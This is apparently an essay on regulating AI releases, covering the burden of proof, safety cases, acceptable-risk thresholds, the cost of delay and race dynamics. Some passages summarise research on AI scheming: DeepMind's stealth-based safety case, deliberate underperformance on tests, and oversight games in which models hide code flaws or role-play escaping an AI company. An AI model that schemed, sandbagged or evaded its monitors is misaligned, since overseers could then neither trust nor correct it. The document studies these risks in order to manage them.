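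The strong form prohibits a potentially dangerous activity until those who want to carry it out show that it is safe. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would not endanger human health or marine life. Only the strong form moves the burden of proof. Under the weak form, a government could restrict Larkfield's assistant after the inconclusive trial, but Larkfield could go ahead if the government did nothing.

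*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, and that developers should carry the burden of proof. It draws on Judge Christopher Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, when the court refused New Zealand's request to reopen a 1974 case about French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof where damage might be irreversible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the information about it.

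This reasoning applies well to AI companies, which hold the weights, the training records and the unpublished test results, but its legal basis is much weaker. A dissent is not binding, and the same court said in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay that a precautionary approach does not in itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that the reversal still lacks sufficient international support.

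They also ask for more than Weeramantry's reasoning supports. They would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects, including any threat of extinction. Nobody fully understands any large model, so a regulator who took this literally would never approve one.

### Proof without certainty

Critics of the second default say that a law requiring proof of an AI model's safety is always a ban presented as a condition, because nobody knows what such a proof would look like. The objection succeeds if "proof" means mathematical proof. A company cannot prove in that sense that no user will ever talk its assistant into something dreadful, although it can prove simpler things, such as that a small program never divides by zero.

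Courts use the word "proof" differently. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that her account is more likely than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is far more demanding but still short of certainty. A rule therefore has to specify who must provide the proof and how strong it must be.

Suppose an assessor studies all the evidence on Larkfield's assistant and concludes there is a 30% chance that it would substantially help a would-be bioterrorist. The table applies four possible rules to this case.

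| Who must show what | Decision |
|---|---|
| Evaluators must show that danger is more likely than not. | Release |
| Evaluators must show at least a 10% chance of danger. | Refusal |
| Larkfield must show that safety is more likely than not. | Release |
| Larkfield must show at least a 99% chance of safety. | Refusal |

The outcome here depends entirely on the standard of proof, whoever carries the burden. People who want developers to carry the burden usually want a demanding standard too, and they should say so, because a developer that only has to show its product is more likely than not to be safe could release a very dangerous one.

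The standard of proof depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to delay a safe one. Suppose it is *k* times as bad, and *p* is the chance that the system is dangerous. Releasing has an expected loss of *p* × *k*, and delaying has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so releasing has the lower expected loss only if *p* is below 1/(*k* + 1). The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By the same calculation, a court that took him literally would convict only if the chance of innocence was below one in 11, or about 9%. If releasing a dangerous assistant is 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one, Larkfield needs to bring the chance of danger below 1%.

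The developer's greater access to information matters when assessors can't agree on a single estimate of the risk. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and one competent assessor puts the chance of danger at 0.1% while another puts it at 30%. If the evaluators carry the burden of proof, they must give the first assessor reason to raise her estimate. If Larkfield carries it, Larkfield must give the second assessor reason to lower his. Larkfield has the model and the records, so it is usually better able than the evaluators to provide such reasons.

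These points do not fully answer the objection. If no available evidence could satisfy a sensible standard for a particular model, the second default does ban that model until better evidence exists. The same is true of a drug that nobody knows how to test. But the ban would cover only models whose possible harms require more evidence than anyone can supply, and developers could end it by finding better ways to produce that evidence.

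### Too much caution

Drug regulation is the standard example of the risks of putting the burden of proof on the maker. A company has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the people a delayed drug would have saved. Critics point to the first COVID-19 vaccine, which Britain authorised nine days before the United States did. But the agency has also been too lenient. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its outside experts, and the manufacturer later discontinued it.

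Aircraft makers carry the burden as well, but hardly anyone complains that planes are too safe, probably because a late airliner mostly costs money, while patients die waiting for a late cancer drug. An AI system that books meetings is like the airliner in this respect, but one that designs medicines may be more like the drug. A possible remedy is to keep the burden on the manufacturer but lower the standard, as the FDA did with vaccines during the pandemic when it authorised emergency use on less evidence than full approval requires.

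Druzin and colleagues quote a more fundamental objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that strong precaution threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Suppose Larkfield's assistant might help one person spread a disease and another cure one. Nobody can show that releasing it is safe, or that withholding it is safe, since patients may die without the cure, so the strong principle forbids both.

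One way to avoid this problem is to apply the principle only to risks that people impose on others. Larkfield would impose the risk of misuse, but it did not give anybody the disease. This restriction fits the complaints about imposed risk that philosophers have tried to explain, but it helps a government less, because a government is accountable for deaths from both misuse and the disease.

Sunstein's own solution is an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For these, he accepts a large margin of safety and asks regulators to choose the cheapest way to achieve it. Druzin and colleagues think advanced AI poses such a risk. The principle settles the choice between releasing and withholding a system if only release could be catastrophic, but not if the withheld system would have stopped a pandemic. Even then, a government can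 usually reverse a decision to wait, but it may be unable to reverse a release.

John McGinnis, another legal scholar, would postpone regulation aimed at preventing extinction until regulators know more, because he regards AI's benefits as certain and the danger as speculative. But regulators will not learn much by waiting if the developers who could investigate have no reason to.

### Building a safety case

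A developer that has to persuade a regulator can use a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Makers of cars, aircraft and medical systems have since adopted it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three components. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this assistant cannot give a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous virus". Evidence is the test results, data and other material that establish facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, often by dividing the claim into sub-claims that people can check separately. A careful case also deals with reasons to think that one of its steps fails. Safety engineers call these rebuttals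 defeaters.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments an AI developer could make into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the system could not cause one given the measures that restrain it, such as filters and monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
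- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

Larkfield's case about viruses would be an inability argument. The table adapts the standard steps that Clymer and colleagues describe.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists have found the main ways to misuse the assistant. | A study by virologists and security experts | Users connect it to other software and find a route the specialists missed. |
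| Anyone using those routes would need help with certain test tasks. | An analysis of each route | Partial help is enough for a determined beginner. |
| The assistant fails the tasks even after extra training on worked solutions. | Test results | It passes some of them. |
| The extra training would have brought out the ability if it existed. | The same method reveals known abilities in other models. | The assistant deliberately underperforms. |
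| The assistant will remain unable for as long as the approval lasts. | Monitoring and an expiry date | Larkfield updates it or gives it new tools. |

Every row has to hold, because one successful rebuttal defeats the argument. Larkfield's case fails at the third row, since its assistant already passes most of the written tests. The laboratory trial was meant to address this failure by showing that good test results do not translate into practical help, but it was too small to show this.

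### When inability runs out

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause severe harm gets weaker as AI improves, since more capable models pass more tests of the relevant abilities. Companies also add many of these abilities on purpose. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini did not have enough of either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth also make a model more useful,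 so the developer weakens its own argument as it improves the model.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for severe harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the market with orders for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to support their point. If one accepted change can do that much damage by accident, a model with the same access might not need exceptional stealth to do it deliberately.

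In the tests, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did not show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but weak support for the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They add that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment when nobody can see how the model works. They praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise, and say the argument's gaps reflect the state of the field.

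Once developers can no longer argue that a system is unable to cause harm, Clymer and colleagues expect them to rely on control, then on trustworthiness and eventually on deference. Larkfield could concede that its assistant knows too much about viruses but argue that its filters keep users from that knowledge. It would then have to show that determined users cannot get past the filters. If a system could get past any available restraint, Larkfield would have to show that the system would not choose to. Clymer and colleagues think that showing this for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances. The burden of proof reasonably grows as a model becomes more dangerous, but developers then have to meet it with less mature arguments.

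A written case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which direct attention to what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case against each AI system and that evaluators weigh it against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that authorities including the British defence ministry have rejected them. That history does not seem a strong reason against paying someone to look for flaws in Larkfield's argument.

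Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. They complain that much of the work on AI safety cases treats a system as safe because its developer found no problems when testing it for deployment. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". If Larkfield could meet its burden of proof by reporting that its tests found nothing, the second default would in practice become the first.

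Frequent updates also put AI safety cases out of date, and the people who wrote a case may not control the updates. A hospital might build a service on Larkfield's model, and Larkfield might then change the model without notice. Lee and colleagues cite such updates as one reason methods designed for stable machines fit AI badly, and they want developers to keep revising the case as new test results come in. But outside review is slow. The six people who examined DeepMind's case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, and that covered only one round of comments.

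## How much risk is acceptable, and the cost of waiting

Before Larkfield can show that its assistant is safe enough, somebody must decide how safe that is. An acceptable risk level is the highest probability of a given harm at which deployment would still be permissible. Defining one requires a harm, a probability and a unit of exposure, such as an hour of flight or a year of living beside a reactor. Without the unit, the probability means very little. A one-in-a-million chance of death would be excellent for a heart operation, but the same risk per cup of tea would kill about 100 people a day in Britain, where people drink about 100 million cups daily.

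### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Makers of large airliners must show that each failure that could destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million hours, about a tenth of them caused by faults in the aircraft's systems, so regulators asked that such faults together cause no more than one accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic faults and divided this limit equally among them.

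*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit of one in 100,000 per hour, which is 10,000 times looser. Both figures can be right, because the looser one appears to be a target for fatal accidents from every cause, including pilot error.

British nuclear inspectors judge the risk of a fatal accident against an upper and a lower figure. For someone living near a site, these are a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by an accident there. Inspectors would not normally accept a new plant above the upper figure, and they seldom press for improvements below the lower one. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The figures are stricter for accidents that kill 100 people or more, at one in 100,000 and one in ten million per year.

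None of these limits transfers directly to an AI model, which has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. If Larkfield adopted a limit of one catastrophe per billion tasks, and its 200 million users each ran one task a day, there would be a catastrophe about every five days. A limit per year would not account for how many copies of the assistant were running, and a limit per release would not account for how long people used it.

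The harm is also different. A crashing airliner kills at most a few hundred people, so its designers can concentrate on how often it crashes. The nuclear limits on individual risk wouldn't distinguish a hazard that kills 8,000 people every year from one with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody, since each person's risk is the same. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from thousands of other valves, but they have no such record for a new AI model.

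### Eight thousand expected deaths

Häggström asks whether a one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills everyone would be acceptable. With eight billion people alive, the calculation is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average over many imagined releases. Everybody dies in one case out of a million, and nobody dies in the rest. Häggström still thinks 8,000 is "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product.

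He would give the figure serious weight but does not think it settles the matter. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such reasoning is valid, since it lets the most far-fetched possibilities dominate every decision.

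Counting future people makes this problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, which would turn the 8,000 expected deaths into ten billion. If humans might settle other galaxies, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction could mean trillions of expected lives lost. Taken literally, these calculations would rule out even crossing a street, which Häggström points out probably has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe.

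These doubts concern minute probabilities, so they do not help a developer whose model has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Häggström puts the present risk from AI development in double-digit percentages, and he reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated it at 10 to 25% in 2023. Häggström does not name the highest risk he would accept, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk.

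### How risk accumulates

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI that person's "Faust parameter", and in 2023 he gave his own as 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts this much risk because humanity faces many other threats to its survival and AI might save us from them. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

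Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole, but a company and its competitors might each treat it as an allowance for every release. If each release has a probability *p* of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster through *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per release, disaster becomes more likely than not after 35 releases, when the chance of having avoided it is 49.3%.

| Risk per release | Releases until disaster is likelier than not |
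|---|---|
| 2% | 35 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| One in a million | About 693,000 |

Keeping the total risk from 35 releases at 2% would require limiting the risk of each to about one in 1,700. Engels and colleagues describe how risk accumulates over time using a half-life, the time after which the chance of having kept control of AI falls to one half. At a 2% risk per release, the half-life is nearly three years if developers release a dangerous new model every month, and about 34 years if they release one annually.

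The calculation assumes that the releases are independent, but they may not be. Suppose every model depends on the same training method, and the 2% is the chance that this method has a fatal flaw that would show up at once. Then one safe release would show that the later ones don't have the flaw either, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, and a flaw might do no harm until a model is capable enough to exploit it. In that case, a series of safe releases would not show that the next one is safe, just as the space shuttle's earlier safe returns did not show that Challenger's last flight would be.

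### The Compton constant

The physicists who studied whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere reported only that it was very unlikely. Later accounts give conflicting figures. Engels and colleagues say that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, and his team put the probability below three in 100,000, though they call the story apocryphal. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. A 2025 newspaper account gives the figure as one in three million. The highest of these figures is 90 times the lowest, so they are a poor precedent for what careful scientists will accept. If Buck was right, Compton's limit allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, which is close to Häggström's 8,000.

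Engels and colleagues use "Compton constant" to mean the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. They want researchers to estimate it, and they began with one proposed safeguard, in which a weaker, trusted AI supervises a stronger, untrusted one.

They tested this in four games in which one language model tried to get away with something and another, the guard, tried to catch or stop it. The games were Mafia, which is a social deduction game, a debate before a judge, an attempt to hide a flaw in computer code, and a role-played escape from an AI company. From the results, the researchers worked out how each side's skill rises with a model's general ability. They measured ability by Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games out of 11.

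They then calculated how well a chain of supervisors would do. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every check has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance that supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
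| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

Supervision generally did worse as the gap widened. Even the result for debate is poor, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

Engels and colleagues say that their method would yield an estimate of the Compton constant only after researchers apply it to more realistic settings. In their experiments, the models were asked to play villains, another model decided whether the escape had worked, and the success rates for chains are extrapolations from single games. Subtracting 9.4% from 100% therefore does not show that the constant is about 91%. The results are still a good reason to reject a safety case that takes for granted that weaker models can supervise stronger ones.

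### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They gave dangerous AI capabilities 21.5% and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks 21%.

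The experts also considered a future in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. In that scenario, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

These figures are alarming, but a "catastrophe" here is any event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost alone. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of around 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The experts' answers are also personal judgements, and Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. Eighteen independent risks of 10%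 would make a catastrophe about 85% likely, but these risks overlap, and one event could count under several of them.

Saeri and colleagues add that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many systems of risk management. That is about 2% a year, or some 2,000 times the upper British figure for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people. The comparison is rough because one figure covers a whole technology and the other a single site. But even if the experts overestimated the risk by a factor of 100, it would still be about 20 times the British figure.

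### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) advised them to estimate the likelihood and impact of each harm, leave a margin of safety for errors in those estimates, and involve outsiders in choosing the thresholds.

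*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to rate the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company had stated a risk tolerance that combined a probability with a severity.

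Some AI companies had defined severe harm without saying how likely it would have to be before they held back a model. OpenAI called a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. An outsider cannot tell from any of these whether a company would release a model with a 1% chance of killing thousands of people, or only one with a one-in-a-million chance.

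The ratings have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the absence of a numerical tolerance is easy to check, and it matters because a company without one still accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, without having to say what that level is.

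### Marginal risk

Companies sometimes argue that regulators should limit marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people would face without it, rather than total risk. If a terrorist can already download an equally capable model, keeping Larkfield's assistant off the market will hardly slow him down. A regulator who ignored this would block some products with little benefit to safety.

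When the baseline for judging a new model is the best model already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved. Suppose a beginner who has only the internet has a 1% chance of making a dangerous virus, and each new model raises that chance by half a percentage point. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after ten releases the chance has risen sixfold, to 6%.

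Stelling and colleagues found clauses of this kind in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor built a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small", and it might then lower its own requirements. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses tie each company's standard to its competitors' behaviour, so all the standards could fall together.

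Raman and colleagues recommend comparing each model with an appropriate base case. One way is to fix the base case, for instance at what a beginner could do without any AI. Larkfield could still argue that its own contribution was small, but it would also have to report how much AI models together had raised the risk.

### The cost of delay

People can die because a useful system arrives late. If a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month, 3,000 people whom it would have saved die during three months of checking, and they matter as much as the victims of a careless release.

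Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delaying superintelligence also carries risks. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases of old age that a superintelligent AI might learn to cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but he will die of the disease without it. Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building such a system to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe.

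His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

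(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a much more modest result, that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though selfish decision-makers who cared only about their own survival would accept more.

If the risk falls while researchers work on safety, launching later may be better than launching now or never. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long it is worth waiting. The table gives some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Discounting at 3% means valuing a year of life about 3% less for each year it lies in the future.

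| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 10% a year, with 3% discounting | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 3.9 years |

If the risk is 50% and never falls, launching immediately is optimal in the model without discounting, and never launching is optimal in the model with 3% discounting. A fairly technical choice about how to value the future can therefore reverse the answer.

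Bostrom's argument supports verification more than it first appears to. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. He also models safety tests and finds that they help, since developers can launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

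In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people who are now alive, although Bostrom's earlier work made the case for future generations. He also objects that the paper calculates how long and how well people would live, which may not be what they want, and never mentions consent. Häggström's guess, which a survey could test, is that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

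Bostrom admits some of these limits. He left future generations for later work, and he told critics that he would not necessarily endorse the paper's moral perspective all things considered. He also acknowledges that people's interests conflict. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left would live longer on average at any risk below 80%, but someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. The heart patient risks only his own life, whereas a launch would risk the second person's life for the benefit of the first.

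The model also overstates the harm of a short wait because it assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, while 170,000 deaths a day is about one in 130. Few of those deaths are relevant to a product like Larkfield's. Bostrom himself doubts that systems short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A company that cites the 170,000 figure should say which of those deaths its own product would prevent, and how soon.

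### Comparing two release dates

A simple inequality shows what the choice depends on. Let *p*₀ be the chance of catastrophe if a developer releases a system now, and *p*₁ the chance if it checks the system first and acts on the results. Let *L* be the number of people the catastrophe would kill, *B* the number of lives the system would save each month, and *T* the length of the checks in months. Checking first saves more lives if

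(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *B* × *T*.

The left side is the number of deaths the checks are expected to prevent, and the right side is the number the delay causes. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people and the checks would reduce its probability from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose also that the system would save 1,000 lives a month and the checks would take three months. The table shows what happens when one of these inputs changes.

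| Change | Deaths prevented by checking | Deaths caused by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 3,000 | Check first |
| The checks take six months. | 5,000 | 6,000 | Release now |
| The system saves 2,000 lives a month. | 5,000 | 6,000 | Release now |
| The checks reduce the risk only to 0.8%. | 2,000 | 3,000 | Release now |
| The catastrophe would kill ten million people. | 50,000 | 3,000 | Check first |

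The inequality depends on the original risk, *p*₀, only in relation to *p*₁, the risk that remains after checking. A 20% risk that no check could reduce would give a developer no reason to spend time checking, but it would be a strong reason never to release the system. Because the inequality only compares two release dates and doesn't show whether either is acceptable, a standard also needs a limit on *p*₁. If a developer intends to release the system whatever the checks find, the checks don't lower the risk, so *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and any delay is wasted.

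Developers can also reduce *B*, the monthly cost of waiting. If most of the benefit comes from a few hundred hospitals, Larkfield could let those hospitals use the system under supervision while it finishes the checks needed to release it to everyone else.

When extinction is possible, a delay can be worthwhile even if many people die because of it. Suppose a system would prevent every death on Earth from its first day. Three months of checks would then allow about 15 million deaths, but would still be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points. For a system that would save 1,000 lives a month, a reduction of one in 2.7 million would be enough, although Häggström's doubts about tiny probabilities would apply here.

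Adding up deaths in this way treats a death from disease and a death that a company causes as equally bad. Many people who object to risk imposed without consent would disagree, and would give more weight to the left side of the inequality.

### When every developer blames its rivals

A careful developer may argue that waiting would only let a reckless one get ahead. If so, the delay adds some risk *r*, because a more dangerous system might take the careful developer's place in the meantime. The left side of the inequality becomes (*p*₀ − *p*₁ − *r*) × *L*. In the first row of the table, with an *r* of 0.3 percentage points, waiting would prevent 2,000 deaths instead of 5,000, and releasing now would be the better choice.

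Bostrom warns that a pause in AI development could drive the work underground, or towards less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could move it into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden, and enforcing a pause might require an oppressive system of control. Most of these dangers come from stopping a whole field for years and are much weaker objections to checking one model for three months, though the worry about less scrupulous rivals applies to both.

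To test the argument, suppose every developer uses it. Larkfield and its one competitor, Northgate, each have a new assistant ready. Three months of checks would reduce either system's chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. Customers will all adopt whichever assistant comes out first, or pick one at random if both come out together. The table shows the risk to the public.

| | Northgate checks | Northgate rushes |
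|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield checks** | 0.2% | 1% |
| **Larkfield rushes** | 1% | 1% |

Larkfield's managers expect Northgate to rush. If it does, the public will face a 1% risk whatever Larkfield does, so by checking, Larkfield would lose its customers and make nobody safer. Northgate's managers reason the same way about Larkfield, so both companies rush, and the public faces five times the risk it would have faced if both had checked. Each company predicted the other's behaviour correctly, but only because the other had made the same prediction.

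If customers would use both assistants, the argument that waiting makes no difference fails even for a single company. The total risk would be about 0.4% if both companies checked, 1.2% if one did and 2% if neither did, so Larkfield's checks would remove 0.8 percentage points whatever Northgate decided.

Häggström compares this behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. He also notes that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. They cannot all have been right to think themselves the safest choice. Saeri and colleagues describe the same incentive, in which a developer that slows down bears all the losses while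 other people get most of the benefit.

A careful developer may save lives by releasing early if a rival will release a more dangerous system regardless and the early release would keep people from using the rival's system. But a developer that skips its checks to stay ahead gives up much of what made it the safer choice. To justify releasing early, it also has to show that the rival is close behind. A developer with a six-month lead can spend three months on checks and still release first.

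Even where the argument is sound, it does not show that rushing is better than a rule that binds everyone. In the example, both companies would prefer such a rule to having none, because neither would lose its place and the risk would fall to 0.2%. They could get the same result by each promising to check if the other does, provided each could confirm that the other had done so. This is harder across borders, and Bostrom warns that countries might cheat on an agreement to pause. When people cite China, Häggström replies that its leaders are unlikely to be any keener than American ones to destroy the world. If Larkfield's only reason for rushing is Northgate, its lobbyists should ask for a rule that delays both.

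## How strong the evidence of safety must be

Suppose Larkfield's competitor Northgate and a newcomer called Pellworth both estimate that their assistants take a harmful step in one task in 1,000. Northgate ran 10,000 realistic test tasks and saw ten harmful steps. If its true rate were above 0.17%, it would have less than a 5% chance of seeing ten or fewer. Pellworth took its estimate from a similar product and saw no harmful steps in 100 test tasks of its own. That result would be equally unlikely only if its true rate were above about 3%, so the true rate could be 30 times its estimate.

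Both companies have the same risk estimate, but Northgate's deserves much more confidence. Confidence is how well the evidence supports an estimate, not how low the estimate is. A company can be very confident that its product is dangerous, or have only a hunch that it is safe. An acceptable risk level sets only how low the estimate must be, so a verification standard must also set how strong the evidence for it must be.

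### Inductive risk

Philosophers have a well-known argument that the evidence required should depend on what is at stake. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, put it roughly like this:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
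4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
5. So scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would want much stronger evidence that the drug was safe. He also pointed out that statisticians used a few significance levels, such as 5% and 1%, out of habit. At the 5% level, a researcher accepts a one-in-20 chance of finding an effect where none exists, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer that chance to another. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

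One objection is that scientists need not accept any claim. A tester could report a 3% chance that Larkfield's assistant gives beginners substantial help with a virus, and leave a regulator to decide whether that is too much. This is useful because people can use the same finding for different decisions. A hospital and a games company might both want to know how often an assistant makes things up, but the hospital should set a stricter standard.

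Rudner replied that reporting a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, so the tester still has to decide whether she has enough evidence to accept it. This reply is incomplete because having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it. But a verifier has to publish something, and she makes many decisions before she has a figure.

The philosopher Heather Douglas developed this point using research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. In 1978, 1980 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours, because some of the tissue was hard to classify. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes false alarms more likely and missed dangers less likely. Pathologists still have to decide how to count these cases even if the final report gives only a probability. People who grade AI tests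 face the same choice whenever an assistant prepares a harmful step and then gives up, so if Larkfield grades its own tests, it chooses which mistake to risk.

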